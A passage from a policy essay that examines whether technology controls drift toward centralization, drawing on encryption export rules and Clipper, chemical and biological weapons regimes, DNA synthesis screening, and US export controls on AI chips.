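| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
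| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | about 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

The first public breaks of 40-bit and 56-bit keys were only two years apart, although the difference in key length implies a gap of 24 years. One reason is that governments could probably have broken 40-bit keys long before the first public break. In 1977, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a machine costing $20 million could break even DES, which uses 56-bit keys, in about a day.

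### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to control encryption inside the United States. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would scramble telephone calls with DES, and the FBI feared that its wiretaps would stop working. On April 16, 1993, the Clinton administration proposed that such devices use a different chip, called Clipper. Its 80-bit keys would protect calls from almost any eavesdropper, but the government could obtain a copy of each key, an arrangement called key escrow.

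Clipper worked in four steps:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a serial number and a secret key of its own, and split a copy of that key into two parts. One part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury Department. Neither part was any use alone.
2. When two people made a call, their devices agreed on a fresh key for that call.
3. The chip sent a short block of data ahead of the conversation. It contained the call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key, along with the serial number and a 16-bit checksum that let the receiving chip confirm the block was genuine.
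4. Police with legal authority to listen read the serial number, asked both agencies for their parts, and joined them to recover the call's key.

The cryptographer Matt Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the strength of the cipher made no difference to government wiretappers, because they only had to decrypt the copy of the key.

In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, reported a flaw in the third step. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average in Blaze's tests. The conversation would then go ahead with the government's strong encryption, but police who decoded the block would get nonsense and could not listen in. The wait would be awkward for a telephone call, though less so for e-mail.

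In its reply, NIST (1994) said that the technology had met its basic design objective and was available to the private sector on a "strictly voluntary basis". But anyone hiding from the police could decline to use Clipper and encrypt with PGP instead. A voluntary system would mostly expose people who had little to hide, which gave the government a reason to make it compulsory later. Industry executives worried that it would. The government also planned to buy Clipper devices and make them easier to export, so a company that refused the chip could be worse off.

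Companies and users still refused Clipper, and the Justice Department was the only significant buyer. Outside experts couldn't properly check the cipher because the NSA kept it secret. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held, and the two collections of keys would have been a valuable target for spies. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed Clipper after the pollsters described it.

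The administration then tried milder versions. In 1995 it offered to let companies export software with 64-bit keys if an approved organization held copies of the keys. Lotus made its own deal for the international version of its Notes software, which used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits. The agency had to search for only the other 40, while anyone else trying to break the encryption faced about 17 million times as much work.

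In September 1997, the House Intelligence Committee approved the most drastic proposal, a bill that would have banned the sale of encryption in the United States from 2000 unless police could get immediate access to the plain text. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, supported it. Later that month, another House committee rejected a similar amendment by 35 votes to 16, and neither version became law.

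### The retreat

In 1996, a National Research Council committee recommended looser export controls on encryption, including easy export of 56-bit DES. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances and could hear the government's secret arguments. The committee concluded that the public could debate the subject sensibly without knowing those secrets, and it opposed any ban on encryption within the United States. It also opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow, although it supported pilot projects, as Tech Monitor reported.

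In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. At first the move changed less than it seemed to, because the Justice Department gained a say over export licences, and companies could export 56-bit products for the next two years only if they promised to build in key recovery, a version of escrow.

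The government eventually dropped that condition. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), a rule of December 31, 1998 let companies export 56-bit products worldwide without individual licences, and stronger ones to banks, health organizations and online merchants in many countries. Five months earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had shown how weak 56-bit encryption was.

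The controls were also challenged in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program but learned he might need an arms dealer's licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government could not require permission to publish it. A federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but then withdrew the decision so a larger panel could rehear the case. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on the web for a course, lost in a lower court, but in April 2000 an appeals court revived his case and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

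By then the government had already changed the rules. It announced the change in September 1999, and the U.S. Commerce Department's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) set out the details in January. After a technical review, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to any non-government customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* notes that this did not apply to terrorist countries, and that courts had ruled both ways on the free-speech challenges. The litigation had put the government at risk of a binding defeat, but too many other things had weakened the controls for any single cause to explain the retreat. For example, more than half of House members had sponsored a bill to relax them.

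### What survived

Companies still had to submit many products for review and report on some exports, and sales to foreign governments could still need a licence. A further rule in October 2000 let exporters classify some products themselves if they notified the government. According to the U.S. Commerce Department, the rule kept the restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

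Officials have simplified the paperwork several times since, but encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list. This is a stable middle ground with very light control. The government learns something about what companies export and can block some sales, but it doesn't decide how strong most people's encryption may be.

The old limit kept causing damage long after its repeal. Software makers in the 1990s had built deliberately weak "export" ciphers into their products, and many websites never removed them. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone intercepting a connection could make a browser and a website use the weak cipher, then break the key for about $100 on rented computers. About a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable, and the researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's site. Two months later, a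 second team announced Logjam, which exploited similar weak ciphers left over from the export rules. The affected users included Americans, whom the export limit had never covered.

### Why escalation failed

The critics are right about the demands. The government began by limiting what companies could sell abroad, then sought access to encrypted calls at home, and in 1997 some lawmakers tried to ban every encryption product that did not provide such access. Each step would have made up for a weakness in the one before. The president, the FBI and a congressional committee were among those making the demands, and all had some power over the outcome.

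But the wider controls never became binding law, and the original limit collapsed. Strong encryption spread from governments and a few specialized companies to billions of people, and no authority decides who may have it. In the toy model, the share of users within reach had fallen. Clipper and the 1997 bill were attempts to raise it again, but they would have sacrificed more sales and privacy than Congress or the public would accept. Officials also had no physical chokepoint like the factories that make AI chips, because copying code doesn't require a factory.

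However, governments kept trying to read encrypted messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described an NSA programme that cost about $250 million a year and aimed in part to make commercial encryption products easier to break. This does not stop anyone from using encryption, so it is not power centralization by the definition used here. But it gave the NSA an advantage that the public could not debate in the way it had debated Clipper. The export controls may also have helped the NSA, because they kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of the 1990s.

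### Apple and the British government

The old demand became more urgent as technology companies made strong encryption automatic. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way it said it could not undo. In 2016 WhatsApp finished switching all its users to end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. These changes also created something like a chokepoint, because a few companies now encrypt the messages of billions of people, and a government can give orders to those companies. PGP had no such chokepoint when it spread in 1991, because people copied it from one another.

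Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets the government send a company a secret "technical capability notice" that requires it to remain able to help with investigations. Apple received one about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts users' online backups with keys Apple doesn't hold. The company withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025, according to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026). *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that users elsewhere could still turn it on in November 2026.

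The order also met resistance from abroad. According to the judges hearing Apple's challenge (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), the US director of national intelligence announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. Six weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that the British government had issued a new order in September. Apple's first legal claim lapsed after circumstances changed, and the company brought a second in July 2026.

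On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice and rejected the argument that admitting this would harm national security. It has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. Carmichael and colleagues expect the parties to aim for a hearing in the first half of 2027.

The British government argues that decisions about public safety belong with elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies", in the words of a spokesperson quoted by Martin. This is a reasonable point about who holds power, since Apple's choice of settings affects hundreds of millions of people who never voted for it. But for almost two years the government would not admit the order existed, so voters could hardly judge it.

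The order has a similar aim to Clipper, but Apple would hold the keys instead of two government agencies. It is narrower than the 1997 bill because British people can still use other companies' encryption. That makes it less of a threat to privacy, but also less useful against a careful criminal.

### The European proposals

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted messages. A service cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages in transit, so it would probably have to use client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks messages before they are encrypted. This could reveal a message's contents even though the encryption key stays secret.

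The proposal has narrowed since then. In November 2025 the EU's member governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, although a critic quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) says the new text would pressure companies to scan "voluntarily". In July 2026 the EU adopted a temporary law that allows voluntary scanning until 2028 but exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that by late November negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law too.

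That exemption is now in doubt. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports a warning from the German Bar Association that Ireland, which is chairing the talks for the member governments, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The lawyers think this could allow client-side scanning. The European Parliament opposes making voluntary scanning permanent and instead wants compulsory searches that are aimed at suspects and approved by a judge.

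Campaigners on both sides are pressing the negotiators. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, says children's safety is at risk without a quick agreement (O'Keeffe, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, 2026). Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, as the campaigner Patrick Breyer reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). The negotiators plan to finish on December 8, 2026. If they fail, the temporary law and its exemption for encrypted messages will remain in force until April 2028.

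## Chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens

Any country with a modern chemical industry could make chemical weapons, but 193 governments have promised not to. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans the weapons but leaves almost all the chemicals and factories with the companies that own them. Governments similarly restrict a short list of dangerous pathogens and leave most of biology open. If restrictions on access can stay partial over time, chemical weapons and pathogens are good places to look for an example.

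### A ban that leaves the factories open

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members comply with the treaty. It groups chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals developed mainly as weapons, with little or no peaceful use. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that could be used to make weapons but also have legitimate uses, and industry produces those in Schedule 3 in large quantities. According to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), governments must declare the sites that handle these chemicals, along with other plants that may be capable of making weapons-related material.

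Inspectors then visit a sample of the sites. The annual report for 2024, OPCW (2025), gives these numbers:

| Type of site | Declared | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |

At that rate, an ordinary chemical plant would get a visit about once every 32 years. The rules for Schedule 1 chemicals are much stricter, and no country may have more than a tonne of them in total. Britain requires a licence to produce, possess or use certain very toxic chemicals. But the British authority also deals with about 350 organisations a year simply to collect information, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025).

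Governments' records of the chemical trade often disagree. When one member ships Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals to another, the two governments should report the same quantity. In 2023, 567 of the 807 shipments large enough to declare (70%) showed discrepancies. Most of these are probably clerical, but the rate is high enough to need explaining. The OPCW follows up with the governments concerned, but it hasn't responded with more inspections. It carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year at the height of the pandemic, and 200 in 2024.

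Members also have a much stronger power that they have never used. Any member government can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it.

There is little sign that the treaty has pushed companies out of chemistry. A chart from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, shows the number of ordinary plants declared rising from 360 to 574, though better reporting may explain some of the increase.

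The number of governments with chemical weapons fell. Eight members of the chemical weapons treaty declared a combined 72,304 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. Having fewer holders normally counts as power centralization, but here the number of declared holders fell to zero, so nobody was left with an advantage over the rest. The nuclear treaty, by contrast, let five countries keep their weapons. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined the chemical treaty, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

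### The export club

The Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries, is older than the treaty. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had attacked Iran with chemical weapons made partly with ingredients and equipment from Western companies. Its members, now 42 countries and the European Union, agree on lists of chemicals, equipment and pathogens that need an export licence, but each government decides which licences to grant. If one government refuses a sale, the others are expected to consult it before approving a similar sale.

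Iran and some other countries outside the Australia Group have long complained that it restricts trade that the Chemical Weapons Convention entitles them to. They have a point, since the members wrote the lists of controlled exports without them. But the group has no inspectors and can't punish anyone. China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, isn't a member, although its own export rules are similar.

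### Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. International teams removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of chemicals that Syria had declared. But President Bashar al-Assad's government had hidden part of its programme, and its forces kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW's investigators identified 20 incidents of likely or confirmed use in Syria, some of them by Islamic State. One attack, on the town of Duma in April 2018, killed 43 people whom the investigators could name.

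The OPCW's members responded by giving investigators more power. In 2014 the OPCW set up one team to check Syria's declaration and another to establish whether attacks had taken place. Neither had the authority to say who was responsible, so in 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW body that did. It blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. Russia, Assad's ally, vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members, none of which has a veto there, voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria.

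In April 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, a penalty no other member had received, Newsday reported. This escalation in response to circumvention lasted for years. But the new powers were for investigating and assigning blame, and no one else lost chemicals or factories as a result. OPCW staff still can't open an investigation on their own initiative, even into a credible allegation, as the director-general reminded governments in *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

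Chlorine was the weapon in 14 of the 20 incidents, yet it is on none of the treaty's three schedules, because people need it to purify water and make plastics. Governments relied on the treaty's general ban on using any toxic chemical as a weapon and tried to identify the attackers. They did not extend the schedules to cover chlorine, although the drift argument implies that they would.

Governments have lengthened the schedules when doing so caused them little trouble. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, which Britain blamed on Russia, the members agreed to add new families of nerve agents to Schedule 1. The additions covered 84 chemicals, according to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, and very few companies had any use for them.

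Assad fled Syria in December 2024, and the new government opened sites and records to inspectors. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW suspected about 100 more. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets. Its teams verified in August that Syria had destroyed 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

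On July 9, 2026, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights. The 2021 decision that suspended them had required Syria to finish correcting its declaration first, and 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still open. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the members had created a special route around that condition in November 2025. The penalty therefore ended sooner than its own terms allowed, which is the opposite of a restriction that can only tighten. However stable the arrangement was, it failed to protect Syrians in the decade before Assad fell, when partial control left them exposed to gas attacks.

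### Germs and the laboratories that keep them

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Trager thinks this is because armies considered germs less effective than chemicals on the battlefield, so governments worried less about checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built an enormous germ weapons programme, which became public in the early 1990s. This violation, one of the largest in the history of arms control, led to demands for wider control, and governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and could expose companies' secrets, and control was not widened.

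The United States was more willing to regulate its own laboratories. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by mail. A 1996 law led to rules that required laboratories to register before sending or receiving certain germs and toxins, known as select agents. Laboratories that kept select agents but did not send or receive them did not have to register.

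In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring everyone who possessed select agents to register and the FBI to vet each person with access. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory, though a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the sender would have been approved for access even if very few people were.

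Some laboratories stopped keeping dangerous pathogens. Iowa State University destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001, after the first attacks, instead of paying to guard it. The number of registered organisations fell from close to 400 in the late 2000s to 291 by the end of 2015 and roughly 230 in the early 2020s. This decline is centralization by the definition used here. The cost of complying probably contributed, much as it does in Peltzman's version of the theory of regulation. But the government also took some agents off the list in 2012, so laboratories holding only those no longer had to register, and research money became scarcer after the boom that followed the attacks.

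A fall in registrations could still leave a few big institutions in charge of the research. In a 2010 study, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University looked for this in published papers on anthrax and Ebola. They found that more researchers and organisations took part after 2002, and that the work did not become centralized around a few gatekeepers. They also found that each paper took two to five times as much research funding as before.

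The study is the best direct evidence on the question, but the US government was spending heavily on biodefence at the time, which would have attracted newcomers even if the rules had deterred others. The study was also published before most of the fall in registrations. Even so, more than 200 universities, companies and public laboratories still work with select agents, and others can register if they meet the standards.

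### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can now order custom DNA from companies. Somebody who can't obtain a dangerous pathogen might try to build one from ordered DNA, so these companies give regulators a new chokepoint. To screen an order, the company compares it with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is.

The industry started this itself in 2009, when several of the largest companies formed a consortium and agreed on a common procedure. The US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. But a customer whom one company turns away can try another, so Trager called in 2022 for a mandatory worldwide system. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for parts of a dangerous virus with 38 companies, and 36 shipped the DNA.

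The Biden administration's 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened orders. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework and called for a plan to cover research without federal funding. The deadline passed without a new version, so for a time the United States had a weaker rule than before.

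The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in a draft Biotech Act in December 2025, and by early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a US bill that would have the Commerce Department require it. These plans would regulate how companies sell DNA but not limit how many may sell it. Some firms that already screen support a compulsory rule, which would impose the same cost on their competitors, so they are partly bootleggers in Yandle's sense. But a small firm can comply fairly cheaply if it can use a shared database.

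### Why control stopped short of monopoly

One leaked copy of PGP could give everyone in the world encryption. A hidden stock of sarin can kill many people, but it runs out and doesn't help anyone else make more. The other scheduled chemicals remain as hard to obtain as before. A violation therefore gives governments a reason to punish the violator, but seldom a reason to change the rules for everyone else.

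Legitimate users have also defended their access. Chemical companies took part in the treaty negotiations and got protection for their trade secrets. Any government that tried to take over the industry would have had to compensate or fight some of its largest employers. Biologists have less money than chemical companies, but hospitals and farmers depend on their work.

One explanation for why powerful states accepted bans on chemical and biological weapons is that they did not much want the weapons. Trager points out that some of them considered these weapons less effective than the alternatives they already had, which made a ban easier to accept and monitoring less essential. Trager also argues that such bans are useful even when somebody violates them, partly because scientists can't openly admit to working on the weapons. But a government that can do without a weapon will tolerate some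 violations of a ban on it, and the same government might be far less tolerant if a technology could decide a war or an economic rivalry. This model may therefore be hard to copy for such technologies.

### If DNA gets much cheaper

Pathogens fit this account less well than chemicals because they multiply, so a single leak could cause a catastrophe. The genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses are also already public. Trager warns that synthesis will become cheaper and more widely available, so more and more people will be able to cause a disaster. Screening would then run into the problem Toner identifies with fixed-capability targets.

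So far, the price of synthetic genes has fallen slowly by the standards of AI. A gene 1,000 letters long cost several thousand dollars in 2000 and costs less than $100 today. A fiftyfold fall over those 25 years would be a drop of roughly 15% a year. At that rate, under the delay formula used earlier, a control that makes evasion ten times as expensive would give about 15 years to develop vaccines and better detection, compared with one year if costs fell tenfold annually.

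The calculation leaves out skill, which has probably stopped more would-be attackers than the price of DNA has. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. AI could supply some of the missing expertise. Pan and Cheng (2025) argue in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that cheap open models make controls aimed at governments insufficient. They propose taxing AI developers according to the risk, with credits for those who reduce it.

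Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory are a more immediate threat to screening, because their owners no longer have to order DNA from a company. Regulators could require manufacturers to build screening into the machines and check who buys them, much as the FCC stopped licensing CB radio users and relied on controls over equipment. Regulators would then have only a small number of firms to supervise, and thousands of laboratories could work freely. These rules would not cover machines already sold without screening, and a government that believed one of those could be used to start a pandemic would have a strong reason to search for them.

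## Export controls on AI chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted who may buy the best ones, mainly to hold back China. For more than two years, the rules expanded much as the drift argument predicts. Chinese buyers found ways around them, officials wrote broader ones, and in January 2025 the government issued a rule that covered the whole world. A new administration dropped that rule four months later, before anyone had to comply.

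### Why chips are a chokepoint

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and a few other companies, including AMD and Google, design most of the rest. Almost all of these companies rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their chips. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China, so Chinese chipmakers have to use older machines, which raises their costs and limits how many advanced chips they can produce.

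This whole supply chain depends on American designs, software and components. The US government therefore claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, even when the chips move between foreign countries. But that authority is harder to enforce once chips leave the factory, because they are small, valuable and easy to resell.

### Chips designed to fit the rules

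The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It restricted chips that passed both of two thresholds. One was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. The other threshold was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

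Nvidia kept the A100's performance, slowed its connections by a third, and sold the result in China as the A800. A year later the bureau dropped the connection test, so a high score was enough to restrict a chip. It also restricted some lower-scoring chips that packed a lot of performance into a small area, since a buyer could otherwise combine several small chips into a powerful one. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just under a new threshold of 2,400.

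| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted in 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Restricted in 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Restricted in April 2025, allowed again that July |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | Licences normally refused until January 2026, then considered case by case |

The 2023 revision also required licences for exports to about 40 more countries, through which chips might reach China, and to companies with Chinese parents wherever they operated. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes these changes as closing loopholes and notes press reports that the government expected to update the rules at least once a year. Officials were therefore planning to widen the controls again before they knew which loopholes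 they would need to close.

Nvidia legally and openly redesigned a chip to fit the published limit. This still circumvented the rule, because Chinese companies got much of the computing power that the rule was meant to deny them.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Chinese buyers also smuggled chips. In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that they could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands a year if they tried (CNAS 2023). It later estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025).

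The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which uses two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, equivalent to almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, and scales up the total by assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

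*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which would be roughly a million H100s. Part of the evidence is trade statistics. China records far more servers arriving from Taiwan than Taiwan records sending there, because many travel through other countries. Those that come through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, much more than ordinary servers cost. But the trade category includes both AI servers and ordinary ones, and SemiAnalysis keeps much of its data for paying subscribers, so outsiders can't check the total.

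In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. It alleges that $510 million of this reached China in April and May 2025 alone. The smallest case in Epoch AI's list involves a college student with six chips. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise them. For a 2024 *New York Times* article, C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organizations buying restricted chips.

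Tighter rules also made smuggling more profitable. After the United States restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally by July, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by Epoch AI.

Many Chinese companies didn't need smugglers because they could rent chips in another country, such as Malaysia, and use them over the internet. This was generally legal until November 2026. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't include these rented chips.

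### A licence for the whole world

If chips can reach China through any country, a government that wants to stop them has a reason to monitor them all. In October 2024 the Commerce Department offered to approve foreign data centres in advance if they met its security standards and the host government gave assurances that the technology would be safe (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration published on January 15, 2025, in its last week in office, went much further. Its first element was a global licensing requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). It sorted countries into three tiers:

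- Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips almost freely.
- Around 120 other countries faced a cap, which for most of them was about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. Small orders did not count towards it, and companies that passed a security review could buy more.
- China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect refusal.

Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India and Israel were in the middle tier. A single American office would have decided how much advanced computing power most of the world could buy.

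Smuggling explains only part of this, since few people thought Portugal was a major route for chips to China. American cloud companies that wanted a general permit would also have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Those quotas make much more sense as a way to keep the largest data centres in the United States than as a measure against smuggling.

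### Why the rule fell

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the rule's burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that it had put in a second tier.

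Both complaints were real. Nvidia had publicly attacked the rule as soon as it appeared, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies. But the Biden administration had heard most of these objections and issued the rule anyway, so the change of government mattered a great deal. It doesn't fully explain the decision to drop the rule, because the new government kept the 2022 and 2023 rules and had just restricted the H20. The new government dropped the rule that annoyed the most allies and threatened the most sales. That rule was also easy to drop, since nobody yet depended on it for the kind of income that Howard expects to keep licences in place.

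A fourth possible reason is that officials had stopped believing in chip controls, although the administration announced guidance against smuggling on the same day it dropped the rule. On January 20, 2025, five days after the rule appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to cause "a reassessment of assumptions" about global competition in AI, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Some people concluded that the controls had failed. But DeepSeek had trained its models largely on chips that Nvidia could legally sell before the 2023 revision, which is at least as good an argument for closing loopholes sooner. Officials also worried that caps would drive middle-tier countries to buy from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, but this concerned caps on friendly countries and didn't apply to restricting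 China.

The administration then loosened the limits on China too. In July 2025 it allowed H20 sales again in return for a share of the revenue. In September it extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they owned. China then threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics need and whose supply China dominates. In November the administration suspended the extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). People who make the drift argument usually imagine an authority facing smugglers, who can't retaliate in this way.

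In January 2026 the United States began reviewing export licence applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming refusal (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200's processing performance score is more than three times the limit set in 2022.

### The rule of November 2026

The same government then began to widen control again. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule restricting the rental of computing power, which took effect three days later. According to its press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides computing power above a certain level to companies from China and other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster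 puts that level at a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. It makes an exception for companies with American headquarters, as long as exporters report the sales. A big American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Malaysia while a local rival waits for a licence. This fits the pattern Stigler described, in which regulation favours established firms over their rivals, whether or not anyone lobbied for the exception.

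The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the restriction on renting chips "a logical extension of existing controls". Under it, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, and the commerce secretary can add more countries to the list of five. Few official documents are likely to state the drift mechanism more clearly. It also formally rescinds the diffusion rule, although a future secretary could rebuild much of that rule by adding countries one at a time.

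The circumstances make it harder to judge why the Commerce Department issued the rule. It did not ask for comments first, and according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, it acted days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down. He has since returned. The scandal behind his departure involved Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company under investigation for possibly diverting chips to China. Bloomberg had reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the administration was also divided, and that the treasury secretary had challenged the commerce secretary in the Situation Room that month. The scandal and the quarrel probably affected the timing. But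 Chinese companies had been renting chips for years, and the Commerce Department had warned about this in May 2025, so some limit on renting was likely sooner or later.

The rule had quick effects. Nanos and colleagues recount that Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, and that banks paused loans for related data centres. They also point out that a gap remains, because Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

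### Tracking where chips are

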